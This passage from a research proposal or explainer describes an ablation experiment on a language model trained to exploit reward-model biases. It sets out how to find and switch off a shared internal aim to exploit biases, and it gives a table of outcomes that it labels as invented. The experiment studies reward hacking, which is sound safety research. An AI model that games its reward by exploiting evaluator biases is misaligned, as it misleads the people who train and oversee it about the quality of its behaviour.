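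2. They use 13 of the unrewarded biases to find the internal activity that drives exploitation. Since the model never earned reward for these, that activity should reflect the shared aim and not a rewarded habit.
3. They hold that activity at its average level on ordinary text, which switches it off without reversing it. They check that the model now exploits the other 13 unrewarded biases no more than it did before the reward training.
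4. They measure how often it still exploits the rewarded biases.

With invented numbers, the three views predict something like this:

| | Unrewarded biases exploited | Rewarded biases exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Before the removal | 40% | 60% |
| After, if the general aim replaced the habits | 5% | 5% |
| After, if the habits remained beside it | 5% | 35% |
| After, if there was never one general aim | 35% | 58% |

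In the last row, the researchers would have failed the check in the third step, because there was no shared aim to switch off.

As in other ablation experiments, shared features could make coexistence look like replacement, and a backup could do the reverse, so the researchers should also measure what each part contributes before ablating anything. They should record logits as well as behaviour, to catch weak habits. Repeating the test at several points in training would show whether the habits fade as the general aim gets stronger. Other researchers could start from the model and training data that Sheshadri and colleagues have released, but they would have to repeat the preference training with many more biases held out.
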